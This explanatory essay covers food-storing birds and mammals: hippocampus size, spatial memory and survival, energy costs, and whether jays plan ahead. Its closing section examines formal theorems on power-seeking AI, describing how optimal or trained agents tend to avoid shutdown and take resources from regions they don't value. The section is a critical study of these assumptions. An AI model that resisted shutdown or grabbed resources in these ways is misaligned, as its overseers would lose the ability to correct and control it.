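Chickadees with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering places, have trouble retrieving their stored food. This finding helped inspire the adaptive specialisation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, natural selection should favour better spatial memory and a larger hippocampus in animals that depend on their caches, because those that remember their caches better are more likely to survive.

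Memory is especially useful because it raises the owner's chance of finding an item without raising the neighbours' chance. In the earlier group of five, a storer that recovered 30% of its items ended up 0.1C behind a neighbour that stored nothing and had a 12% chance of finding each item (C is the cost of storing one item). If a better memory raised its recovery to 40%, the storer would end up 0.4C ahead.

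Researchers first tested the hypothesis by comparing species. Brodin's latest figures cover ten species of tits and chickadees. Highly specialised hoarders average 2.25 cubic millimetres of hippocampus per gram of body mass, hoarders of intermediate specialisation 1.17, and non-hoarders 1.04. The groups differ significantly, but nearly all of the difference is between the specialists and the other two groups. The two lower averages are only 0.13 apart, while species within each group typically vary by about 0.3. So a tit that stores a moderate amount may need no more hippocampus than one that stores nothing. The test also does not correct for shared ancestry.

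Behavioural tests produced weaker results. Healy reports that storers often did better than non-storers on spatial memory tasks, but the difference was smaller than researchers had expected and often not significant. For some years, the clearest difference seemed to be that storers relied more on a feeder's position than on its colour. Later tests found that great tits, which don't store food, also preferred position after enough practice, and that mountain chickadees, which do store food, preferred colour in one task.

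In *A larger hippocampus is associated with longer-lasting spatial memory*, Biegler, McGregor and colleagues tested the duration, capacity and precision of birds' spatial memory separately. Coal tits, which store food, remembered locations for longer than great tits did, but they didn't remember more locations or remember them more precisely. A bird that leaves seeds for months needs a long-lasting memory, but Healy notes that the delays in laboratory tests have not matched those in the wild.

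*Memory and brain in food-storing birds* (2008) reviewed the evidence on hippocampal volume and found it inconsistent. Birds might not always use memory to find their food, and North American species might differ systematically from Eurasian ones. Researchers also had no consistent definition of a specialised hoarder or of relative hippocampal volume. The review left open the possibility that the hypothesis was false. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes a further weakness of comparisons between species, which is that researchers could never clearly separate a species' memory from other characteristics, such as body shape, that might affect its test performance.

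### Chickadees from mild and harsh winters

Comparing populations of one species avoids many of these problems. The black-capped chickadee lives from Kansas to Alaska and stores food throughout its range, but it should depend on its caches more where winters are harder. For *Hippocampal volumes and neuron numbers increase along a gradient of environmental harshness* (2008), Roth and Pravosudov caught 12 birds at each of five sites during the autumn storing season and examined their brains.

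| Site, from harshest to mildest winter | Hippocampus (mm³) | Neurons in hippocampus (millions) | Dates of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairbanks, Alaska | 28.15 | 1.95 | 18–20 September |
| Prince George, British Columbia | 26.60 | 1.88 | 29 September–1 October |
| Missoula, Montana | 25.07 | 1.74 | 10 October |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | 25.03 | 1.73 | 15–17 October |
| Manhattan, Kansas | 23.15 | 1.58 | 21–23 October |

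The Alaskan birds weighed less than the Kansas birds, but their hippocampus was 22% larger and had 24% more neurons. All five sites fell in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in 120. The perfect order was partly luck, because Montana and Colorado were nearly tied.

The study can't show which feature of a northern winter matters, because temperature, snow depth and day length all varied in the same order from north to south. Birds from further south were also caught later, so if the hippocampus shrank during the autumn, the capture dates alone would have made theirs smaller.

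Pravosudov, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental Influences on Spatial Memory and the Hippocampus in Food-Caching Chickadees*, review several findings that make these alternatives less likely. Seasonal changes in the hippocampus have no clear connection with seasonal demands for storing food. A second set of black-capped chickadee populations, from mild Washington State to harsh Maine, showed the same pattern without the large differences in day length. Mountain chickadees at three elevations in the Sierra Nevada also showed it. Birds at higher elevations, where winters are longer and snowier, stored more food, had better spatial memory and had more neurons in the hippocampus.

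Differences in practice probably don't explain these differences. Young tits need to hide and find food only a few times for the hippocampus to reach full size, and every wild chickadee does so far more often. Pravosudov and colleagues describe chickadees from Alaska and Kansas that researchers took from the nest at ten days old, before their eyes had opened, and kept in the same laboratory conditions for life. The Alaskan birds still stored more food, remembered locations better and had more hippocampal neurons.

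This is good evidence that the differences between the populations are inherited. It doesn't fully establish that they are genetic, because a mother can also affect her chicks through hormones in the egg, and nobody had tested for that. The experiment also shows why neuron counts are more reliable than volume. Captivity can shrink a chickadee's hippocampus by about 30% without changing the number of neurons.

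### Do birds with better memories live longer?

If selection produced these differences, birds with poor spatial memory should die sooner. *Natural Selection and Spatial Cognition in Wild Food-Caching Mountain Chickadees* (2019) tested this at high elevation in the Sierra Nevada. First-year birds that survived to their second winter had done better on a spatial learning task than those that disappeared. Adults also did better than first-year birds, yet individual birds didn't improve from one year to the next. Thornton and Boogert conclude that adults likely did better because worse learners had died, not because adults had more experience.

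Adults also did better than young birds on a reversal task, in which a bird has to learn that the food has moved. But performance on that task didn't predict which young birds survived, and individuals didn't get better at it with age, so neither selective survival nor experience explains the adults' advantage.

Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, followed 227 birds for longer. They hung eight feeders in a square frame, each with a motorised door that read a tag on the bird's leg. Only one door opened for each bird. The researchers counted how many wrong feeders a bird tried before it reached the right one. A bird that was guessing would average 3.5. After four days they assigned each bird a different feeder to test reversal learning.

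The birds lived 2.1 years on average. Welklin and colleagues' model predicts a lifespan of 3.1 years for the best spatial learners and 1.2 for the worst. Its estimate implies that lifespan was about a third shorter for each additional mistake a bird made per visit, averaged over its first 20 visits. The relationship held among the 178 birds that survived their first winter, so deaths before then don't fully explain it. The researchers found no significant relationship between lifespan and reversal learning, which they measured in 207 birds.

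The feeders themselves are unlikely to have kept the better learners alive, because slow learners visited as often and also got a seed on every visit. Differences in health probably don't explain the correlation between learning and survival either. Poor health would presumably make a bird worse at reversal learning too, but performance on the two tasks was unrelated.

It is less certain that caches are why good learners live longer, because Welklin and colleagues didn't measure how much stored food each bird recovered. Remembering places has other uses. Thornton and Boogert point to African striped mice, in which males with better spatial memory were more likely to survive the summer drought. Male New Zealand robins with better spatial memory raised more young, and although robins store food, the benefit apparently came from finding larger prey. The evidence that caches explain the benefit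 is stronger in chickadees, because good spatial memory seems to help them in winter, when they rely on stored food, and not when they are feeding chicks.

### The price of a larger hippocampus

Gram for gram, brain tissue uses about 16 times as much energy as muscle. Brodin suggests that a small bird in winter therefore doesn't have enough energy to enlarge one part of its brain without cutting back on another. This could explain why great tits and blue tits, which don't store food, do better than storing species in tests of problem solving, impulse control and learning by watching others. British tits began opening milk bottles on doorsteps in 1921 to get at the cream. An analysis of how the habit spread suggested that birds had invented it separately in at least 89 places.

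But the extra tissue is very small. The Alaskan chickadees had 5 cubic millimetres more hippocampus than the Kansas ones, which is about 5 milligrams in a 770-milligram brain. By Brodin's averages, an 11-gram specialist would have about 13 cubic millimetres more than a non-hoarder of the same weight, or slightly under 2% of its brain. If the hippocampus uses energy at about the same rate as the rest of the brain, this difference seems unlikely to force a bird to give up other abilities.

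Storing food may demand more of a bird than the size of its hippocampus suggests. Chickadees keep adding neurons to the hippocampus as adults, at almost three times the rate of house sparrows, which don't store food. Memorising also takes time. A tit that has just hidden a seed typically turns its head and inspects the spot with one eye, and it may do this tens of thousands of times a year.

The evidence for a trade-off between spatial memory and problem solving comes mainly from a few species of tit, and comparisons within species don't support it. The hand-reared Alaskan chickadees were better than the Kansas birds at both solving new problems and remembering locations. Among the birds Welklin and colleagues tested, good spatial learners were neither better nor worse than others at reversal learning. Great tits may be good problem solvers simply because they don't store food and must keep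 finding new sources of it.

### Brains or fat

The cognitive buffer hypothesis proposes that intelligence can protect an animal from scarcity. An animal with a large brain might find food that others miss, or change its methods when its usual food runs out. In some comparisons between species, larger brains go with longer lives. Welklin and colleagues caution that large-brained species also differ in how much energy they use and how long they take to mature, and that at least one comparison within a species found the opposite. Their own results in chickadees don't fit the hypothesis either, because reversal learning, a common measure of flexibility, didn't predict lifespan. But chickadees may be a poor test, because a bird with thousands of caches has less need to improvise.

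Enlarging the whole brain takes far more energy than enlarging the hippocampus. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, emphasise that the brain needs energy without interruption, even during a food shortage. Hibernators are the extreme case. *Hibernation constrains brain size evolution in mammals* (2018) used brain sizes from 1,104 species to test the prediction that hibernators have smaller brains for their body size, and reached the conclusion in its title. If the constraint comes from an interrupted food supply, it should be weaker in hibernators that wake to eat stored seeds, such as chipmunks, than in ground squirrels that live on their fat.

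Animals can also survive a shortage on body fat, which seems to compete with brain size. In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that humans could fuel a large brain because their gut became smaller. They analysed organ weights from 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. After controlling for fat-free body mass, they found that species with larger brains had less fat, but did not have smaller guts or other energy-intensive organs. They interpret large brains and fat as alternative protections against starvation.

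Extra fat makes it harder for an animal to move, and so to carry out a clever plan for finding food, but its brain still uses as much energy. The trade-off between fat and brain size should therefore be strongest where extra weight hinders movement most. Among 120 mammal species, those living mainly in trees had smaller brains if their weight varied more through the year, and this variation is a rough sign of how much a species relies on fat. Species living mainly on the ground showed no significant relationship. This fits the idea that fat hinders climbing more than walking, but a significant result in one group and not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

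Humans have an unusually large brain and a lot of fat for a land mammal. Walking on the ground may have made this combination possible, because carrying fat along level ground takes less effort than carrying it up a tree. A reliable food supply would also help, since an animal with plenty of energy can maintain both. Differences in food supply can hide a trade-off among individuals, much as rich people often have both a bigger house and a bigger car, even though spending more on one leaves less for the other. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found that larger-brained females in a species of pipefish had less fat around their organs, but several of the fish's other organs that use a lot of energy tended to be large or small together, probably because some fish had eaten better than others.

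### Do cleverer animals store more?

Chickadee populations with better spatial memory store more food, but this doesn't show that the birds with the best memories within a population store the most. *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* notes that there is little research on how memory affects the number of caches wild animals make. A better memory could reduce storing, because a bird that recovers more of its seeds can hide fewer. If it needs 10,000 seeds for the winter, it has to hide about 33,000 when it recovers 30% of them and only 25,000 when it recovers 40%. But if the bird can always use more food, a better memory gives it a reason to hide more, since each hidden seed is more likely to be recovered and so is more valuable.

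General problem-solving ability has no consistent relationship with storing. Great tits are the best problem solvers among the tits and store nothing, but crows and jays are among the cleverest of all birds and nearly all the species with records store food. (Whether jays do so with a future need in mind is a separate question.)

Cognitive ability seems to have more to do with the kind of store. Scatter hoarding in mammals is linked to larger brains, and Mahoney and Pasch found that it is also linked to a larger hippocampus. A scatter hoarder has to rely on memory, while a larder owner can rely on fighting. Caches may also suit a large brain better than fat does, because they can supply energy through a shortage without slowing the animal down. But these comparisons measured fat and types of store separately, so they can't show whether cleverer animals keep larger reserves overall.

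## Do animals store food because they plan ahead?

A jay that buries an acorn in October may not eat it until February, but it need not know about this later benefit. It could bury the acorn because natural selection favoured jays that store food, because it has learned from earlier caches, or because it expects winter. Burying the acorn would look the same in all three cases.

### Three ways to get the same hoard

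If natural selection explains why jays store food, a jay inherits an urge to bury acorns when the days get shorter, because ancestors with that urge were more likely to survive and breed. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, point out that even the gut bacterium *E. coli* prepares for the future in this sense. It encounters the sugar lactose early in its passage through the gut and maltose later, and it switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before it reaches that sugar. Natural selection can produce such preparation wherever organisms vary genetically and events reliably follow the same order.

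A jay could learn to store food for winter without planning ahead. It buries a few acorns for some other reason, finds them in winter, and buries more the next autumn because the earlier ones fed it. This is hard to learn because the reward comes so long after the act, but memory could solve that problem. If digging up an acorn reminds the jay of burying it, the meal can strengthen the jay's tendency to bury more. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, call this explanation the Mnemonic Association Hypothesis.

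If a jay plans ahead, it buries acorns because it expects to be hungry later. It could then respond correctly to a new situation the first time, before it had learned whether caches there succeeded or failed.

Experiments can separate these explanations because each makes different predictions in unusual circumstances.

| Source of the long horizon | A young jay that has never known a winter | A jay whose caches always disappear | A jay that expects one place to lack food tomorrow but has never cached there |
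|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Stores food | Keeps storing | Has no special reason to store there |
| Learning from recovered caches | Stores little | Gradually stops | Has no special reason to store there |
| Foresight | Stores little | Stops once it expects the loss | Stores there at the first opportunity |

An animal may combine all three. An inherited urge could make a jay store food, while learning or foresight affects which food it stores and where. An experiment might therefore show that a jay plans for the next day when it chooses a hiding place, without showing that foresight is why it hides food.

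### The urge to store

Young squirrels gather and store food before they have seen a winter, which Suddendorf and colleagues take as proof of instinct. The strength of the urge also seems to be inherited, since the hand-reared Alaskan chickadees stored more than the Kansas ones.

Several bodily signals can strengthen or weaken this urge. Short days and unpredictable food both make chickadees hoard more, but apparently through different mechanisms. According to O'Hagan and colleagues, unpredictable food raises the stress hormone corticosterone in mountain chickadees, but short days do not when the birds have unlimited food. In one experiment, injections of the appetite hormones ghrelin and leptin made coal tits eat less and hoard less, but a later study found that ghrelin had no effect on hoarding.

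Hunger and the urge to hoard may tend to rise together, but O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that the stronger of the two determines whether a bird eats a particular seed or hides it. A coal tit often starts eating a nut and then hides the rest, perhaps because a few bites reduce its hunger while its urge to hoard stays high.

This could also explain why tits hoard much less in winter than in autumn. In autumn, a tit can satisfy its hunger quickly and hide most of what it finds. In midwinter, it may be just as ready to hoard, but it is hungry and eats the food instead. The bird would build up a store in autumn without estimating how much it will need. O'Hagan and colleagues propose testing this by giving birds unlimited food in late winter, when they should start hoarding intensely again. Birds at garden feeders seem to do this, but the evidence is only informal.

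The experiment with bitter peanuts is further evidence that the urge to hide food is automatic. Half an hour after the coal tits had hidden their nuts, the researchers let the birds back in to retrieve them. The birds retrieved about a third of the nuts, taking bitter and plain ones equally often, so they apparently didn't remember which were bitter. They then hid 66% of the retrieved nuts again. Moving food can protect it from thieves, but a simpler explanation is that a coal tit tends to hide any food it is holding and doesn't finish, whether the food is new or from an old cache.

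Scrub-jays, North American relatives of the Eurasian jay, keep storing food even when they gain nothing from it. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, De Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) gave the birds only one place to cache and never let them benefit from using it. If recovering food kept the behaviour going, the birds should have gradually stopped, but they continued. The result is weaker evidence against foresight, because a captive jay with spare food loses little by hiding some of it and might do so even if it expected to lose it all.

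### What animals adjust

When the same scrub-jays could choose between two places to store food, one where they could always recover it and one where they never could, they soon learned to use the first. De Kort and colleagues then moved the birds' caches from one place to another, and added a third place that never held food. The jays avoided the place their caches had been taken from, but used the other two equally. They seem to have learned where not to store food rather than where they would find it.

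Jays can also learn what not to store. Amodio and colleagues describe an experiment in which scrub-jays stopped caching a food that had always spoiled by the time they recovered it. Rats appear to be less flexible. McKenzie, Bird and Roberts reported in 2005 that rats kept caching in places where their food spoiled or disappeared, even though they returned only 45 minutes later.

Fox squirrels adjust how carefully they store each nut. In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014) handed nuts one at a time to 23 wild squirrels on the University of California, Berkeley campus. They tested ten squirrels in summer, when the trees provide little food, and 13 others in autumn. Each session used 15 nuts, in runs of five that alternated between peanuts and hazelnuts.

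| Average behaviour | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Time turning a nut over in the paws | 5.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Time digging and filling in a cache | 41.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds |
| Part of that time spent covering the nut | 8.5 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Hazelnuts cached | 76% | 99% |
| Peanuts cached | 22% | 41% |

In summer, the squirrels ate more of the nuts but took more care over the ones they stored. In autumn, they stored nearly every hazelnut and worked quickly. They also carried hazelnuts for 34 seconds on average, compared with 17 for peanuts. The peanuts generally provided more calories per nut, but their soft shells make them more likely to spoil, so it makes sense to eat them and store the hazelnuts.

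The squirrels' effort declined in some respects during a session, possibly because 15 free nuts led them to treat food as plentiful, or because they were tired or full. The seasonal comparison is also limited because it covers one summer and one autumn with different squirrels. Delgado and colleagues didn't track what happened to the caches, either. Even so, the squirrels clearly treated some nuts differently from others.

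A squirrel could do all of this without thinking about winter. It can feel a nut's weight and shell, see other squirrels nearby and notice how much food it has found lately. An inherited rule such as "carry heavy, hard-shelled nuts further" would produce some of the same behaviour. To find evidence of foresight, researchers need a situation where an animal's present state favours one choice and its future needs favour another.

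### Storing for tomorrow's breakfast

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a need they don't currently feel. If so, a full animal might store food by instinct or habit, but never because it expects to be hungry tomorrow.

Raby and colleagues tested this in 2007 with scrub-jays. Over six days, each bird spent some mornings in a compartment that always had breakfast and others in one that had no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store any. On the sixth evening, they could enter both compartments and unexpectedly received whole food items. *Time in mind*, a review of research on animals' and humans' sense of time, reports that the eight birds had already eaten their fill but still stored an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

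In a second experiment, the birds got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and kibble, a dry dog food, in the other. When they could store both foods, they tended to put each one in the compartment where it had been missing. They had only one chance to cache in each experiment, so they could not have learned what to do by recovering food from these compartments earlier.

Correia and colleagues tried a different approach the same year. Jays that have just eaten a lot of peanuts prefer kibble, and vice versa, so the researchers fed the birds one food before they cached and the other before they recovered their caches. A bird full of peanuts while caching would therefore want peanuts at recovery, when it was full of kibble. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, report that the birds stored less of the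 food they were full of in the first trial. In the next two trials, they switched to storing the food they would want at recovery, 210 minutes later.

If a bird full of peanuts stores peanuts, its present appetite can't be the reason. But the switch came only after the birds had recovered caches once. A bird might have found the peanuts especially good at that point, remembered hiding them, and become more likely to hide peanuts again. This explanation, the Mnemonic Association Hypothesis, requires a good memory but no thought of the future. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* summarises a more basic objection from Suddendorf and Corballis, who denied that the jays had shown a preference for storing the food they would later want more.

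Learning from recovery can't explain the breakfast experiments, because the birds had nothing to recover. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may simply tend to store a food in places they don't associate with it. This habit, called compensatory caching, would spread each food widely and so limit how much a thief could take by raiding one kind of food. Wild American crows do something similar. Observers never saw them hide walnuts close to the walnut trees, and some crows carried the nuts as far as two kilometres.

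Neither mnemonic association nor compensatory caching can explain all the results alone, but Amodio and colleagues point out that together they can. Foresight would explain them with a single ability, though a much more demanding one. Two simple mechanisms seem at least as plausible in a bird that depends on hiding food, so these experiments alone don't establish foresight.

### Can experiments tell planning from habit?

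Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensatory caching should lead to opposite choices. In the simpler of their two experiments, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days and found food every other day. A jay that found food on day 1 would visit the first compartment on days 1, 4 and 7, and find food there on days 1 and 7 only. A compensating jay should store little in that compartment because it usually had food, while a planning jay should store more there because it will be empty on day 10 if the pattern continues.

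When the six jays could store food in all three compartments, three spread it almost evenly, and the choices of the other three were at least partly compatible with compensatory caching. Amodio and colleagues calculated how probable several statistical explanations were, given the data. An even spread had a probability of 72%, compensatory caching at most 16% and planning 0.2%. In the other experiment, which used two foods instead of food and no food, the most probable explanation, at 99.7%, was that individual birds had favourite foods and didn't care where they stored them.

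The result is less decisive than these percentages suggest. Each bird had only one test. In the two-food experiment, one jay stored nothing, another stored a single nut, and a third made 28 of the 62 caches. The task was also hard because, to plan correctly, a jay had to combine a three-day cycle of places with a two-day cycle of food after only three 15-minute visits to each compartment. In the breakfast experiments, each compartment always offered the same thing and visits lasted hours, so a jay that failed this test might still be able to prepare for breakfast under those simpler conditions. Amodio and colleagues conclude that their results rule out only very large effects of planning or compensation.

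Attempts to find the same ability in other species have had mixed results. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays failed the breakfast test. In experiments on whether animals can act against a current desire in order to satisfy a future one, squirrel monkeys succeeded but rats and rhesus macaques failed. Critics dispute whether even the successes show human-like foresight.

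In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) built simulated birds that couldn't plan. Each bird had a level of hunger for each food, a memory of what it had stored, where and how long ago, and a preference for storing each food in each place. Two rules changed these preferences. Finding good food in a cache strengthened the preference that had led the bird to store it, while finding spoiled food or nothing weakened it. Being hungry in a place also slowly strengthened the bird's preference for storing food there.

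The hunger rule can explain Raby's breakfast experiment. A jay spends several hungry mornings in one compartment, so its preference for storing food there grows, and it acts on that preference when it gets food in the evening. At no point does it imagine the next morning. (This kind of learning is called model-free, because the learner keeps preferences for actions without a model of what the actions lead to.)

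Brea and colleagues simulated 28 published experiments on caching birds, including 11 on planning. They compared a model in which birds couldn't plan, but experience changed their storing preferences, with one in which birds recalled similar occasions, replayed what had happened next and used the outcome to decide where to store food. The planning model matched the real results no better. When the researchers stopped experience from changing the storing preferences, the simulations became worse at reproducing the planning experiments, but not the others. An urge to store food may therefore be enough to explain what jays do, provided experience can redirect it.

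This is strong evidence that the published results can be explained without foresight, but weaker evidence that jays lack it. The model has about twenty kinds of adjustable quantity, and Brea and colleagues fitted them separately to each experiment. When they used the same settings for all 28 experiments, their models couldn't capture how much the results varied. They also tested only one way of planning, and another might have fit the results better. They proposed an experiment that should distinguish their two models with a moderate number of birds.

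The simulations also suggest that many of the original experiments were too small. With as many simulated birds as there were real ones, the model reproduced the significance of the most important statistical tests only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, it did so for 85–90% of the tests. Brea and colleagues therefore suggest that the Canada jays' failure may be due to the sample of only six birds. The same applies to the six Eurasian jays, and a success with eight scrub-jays needs replication because that sample was also small.

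The Eurasian jays are not a good test of the hunger rule either. The rule predicts that birds store more food in places where they have often been hungry. Compensatory caching predicts roughly the same thing, and it explained the jays' choices less well than the assumption that they spread their food evenly. But Brea and colleagues assumed that hunger takes between 100 and 500 minutes to have much effect on storing preferences, so the jays' 15-minute visits may have been too short for the rule to apply.

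The evidence for an inherited urge to store food is therefore much stronger than the evidence for foresight, and jays can clearly learn to direct that urge. Scrub-jays may also plan for the next meal or the next morning. But no experiment described here shows a bird preparing for a need months away, and the breakfast experiments tested where jays store food, not why they store it. If jays have foresight, it probably improves their hoards slightly but isn't the reason they store food.

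### How can an impatient animal store food for months?

In the laboratory, many animals seem too impatient to save food. Researchers offer them a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later to measure how quickly a reward loses value as the delay grows, an effect called delay discounting. According to Thom and Clayton, rats and pigeons typically won't tolerate delays of more than a few seconds. Carrion crows and ravens have waited as long as 320 seconds to exchange one food for a better one. That is a long wait for a bird, but much shorter than the months between storing food and eating it in winter.

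A hyperbolic curve usually describes these choices well. A reward of size A after a delay D has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. Many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would choose $100 in a year over $50 in six months. If k is 0.25 per month, $100 in six months is worth $40 now, which is less than $50. But $100 in a year is worth $25 now, while $50 in six months is worth only $20.

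Now suppose that a five-second delay halves the value of food to a bird, so k is 0.2 per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a seed eaten then is worth about 1/1,700,000 as much as a seed eaten now. A bird that used this calculation to decide whether to store food would never store any.

The actual risks of storing are much smaller. At the rate of loss Brodin measured for willow tit caches, about a quarter of the seeds remain after a hundred days. The bird may also die before it can eat them, but a seed in winter may be worth far more than one in autumn. Natural selection can therefore favour storing even in an animal that would not wait ten seconds for a second pellet.

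Thom and Clayton looked for discounting in caching itself. They gave eight scrub-jays mealworms and three trays to store them in, then returned one tray after 1 hour, one after 25 and one after 49. A jay that wanted its food sooner should have put more in the tray that came back first, but the birds showed no preference even after several trials. In a second experiment with a single tray, jays stored an average of 5.2 of 20 wax worms when the tray came back after seven minutes and 5.0 when it came back after 26 hours.

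The birds may not have learned how long each delay would be. Even seven minutes may have been too long for the prospect of recovering food to affect their choices, but Thom and Clayton think this unlikely because the jays in Correia's experiment seemed to prepare for a meal 210 minutes away. Or the jays may have known about the delay but not cared. A null result from so few birds can't show which explanation is correct.

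The puzzle mostly disappears if scrub-jays have separate drives to eat and to cache, as earlier experiments suggest. In the usual laboratory test, an animal compares two meals, and the delay reduces the value of the later one. When a jay holds a worm, its hunger competes with an urge to hide food, which need not depend on when the jay will recover it. The jay can therefore cache food without being willing to wait for a meal. Thom and Clayton speculate that foresight might add to this urge when recovery is only hours away, but that beyond some limit the urge alone drives caching.

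Impatience could still matter when the jay returns to its caches, because it can then eat the food immediately. Eating it early would leave less for later in the winter but would prevent losses to thieves and decay. Scrub-jays typically recover their food sooner than Clark's nutcrackers do, and they store more perishable food, such as insects. Thom and Clayton suggest studying delay discounting at recovery, when a jay has a real choice between eating now and later.

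## What do the theorems about power-seeking assume?

The theorems about power-seeking AI mostly concern agents that always choose the action that best serves their goals. They are attempts to prove versions of Omohundro's claim that such agents will tend to do similar things whatever those goals are. A scrub-jay, by contrast, can store food without calculating anything about the future.

A biologist assumes that every willow tit has the same goal, in effect to leave descendants, and asks which environments make storing food worthwhile. Most of the theorems about power-seeking instead assume a fixed environment and describe how many goals would make an action worthwhile there. They can show that keeping options open is worthwhile for most goals in a certain kind of environment, but not how common such environments are.

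### Power as average achievable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, such as positions in a maze, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor d between 0 and 1.

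Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagine drawing reward functions at random, finding the most value the agent could get under each one, and taking the average. The power of an agent in state x is

POWER(x) = ((1 − d)/d) × average of [V(x) − R(x)].

Here R(x) is the reward for the agent's current state, and V(x) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from now on, including R(x). Subtracting R(x) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect. Multiplying by (1 − d)/d turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as d approaches 1.

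Suppose that every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, which has an average reward of 2/3. With three states, the average rises to 3/4. Turner and colleagues describe a room with two spots, where the agent can stay in the first but has to leave the second after each visit. Its power there is about 0.58 when d is close to 1, because an agent that prefers the second spot can be there only half the time.

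### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

These figures depend on which reward functions are likely. If the agent is sure to value only being off, it has the most power when off. To make a claim about most goals, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, and count how many of these versions favour each action.

Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in either of two other states. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of another state makes staying on optimal, so shutdown can't be optimal in most assignments. Keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions because the highest reward is more likely to fall in a large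 set of states than in a small one.

Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If going left means running into a ghost, most reward functions favour going another way, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring. This is because the agent could end up in thousands of situations if it stays alive, but only one if it dies.

The proof that holds for every discount factor requires the larger set of options to contain a copy that matches the smaller one, including in the timing of rewards. Few environments are this symmetrical. The result about shutdown applies more widely, but it assumes that the agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future, so delay doesn't matter.

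Power-seeking is not always optimal even in these models. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The northern state gives access to more places, but going there is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 accumulate resources, but the theorems do not prove this.

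### Imperfect and trained agents

No real agent is optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument doesn't require optimality. A decision procedure only has to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its target would change which option it picks. If more changes turn it towards the larger set of options than away from it, most of its possible targets will lead it to that set. The paper's examples range from optimal choice to choices based on what an agent has learned from its environment.

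Training also makes some goals more likely than others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end were both consistent with that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

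Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't determine the rewards there, so reassigning them among the new states gives another goal that fits its training equally well. If the agent can reach n states and keep revisiting them, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is nine.

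Only states that are close enough count towards n. If the agent needs m steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the condition works out as

d^(m − 1)/(1 − d) > 1.

When d is 0.9, this includes states up to 22 steps away. When d is 0.5, it includes only those one step away.

The model also assumes that no reward is negative, and that the agent collects the shutdown reward once but can collect others repeatedly. If every step brought a loss, shutting down could be attractive because it would end the losses. A more doubtful assumption is that training picks at random among the goals that fit. When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent made a mistake closely related to what it had learned, which we would not expect if its goals for new situations were random.

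### Resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's resources determine what it can do in each. The agent values the final state of each region separately and chooses the strategy with the highest total value.

Suppose that the agent doesn't care what happens in one region but could gather resources there. It may have to invest some resources first, as with solar panels, provided it gets them all back. If the extra resources let it achieve more elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The agent may take them even if it cares somewhat about the region. For example, if it could lose at most 5 units of value from what happens there, and the resources would gain it 8 units elsewhere, it will still take them.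 If they would gain it only 4, the theorem doesn't settle whether it will.

In their example, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, or use a unit to change a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If a region it doesn't value contains 100 bits, and there are at least 100 zeros to change elsewhere, it burns at least 99 of the 100. But if there are only five zeros elsewhere, it needs to burn just five bits. Burning the other 95 would make no difference to it, so the theory doesn't predict whether it will. Even a slight preference against burning bits would make it stop at five.

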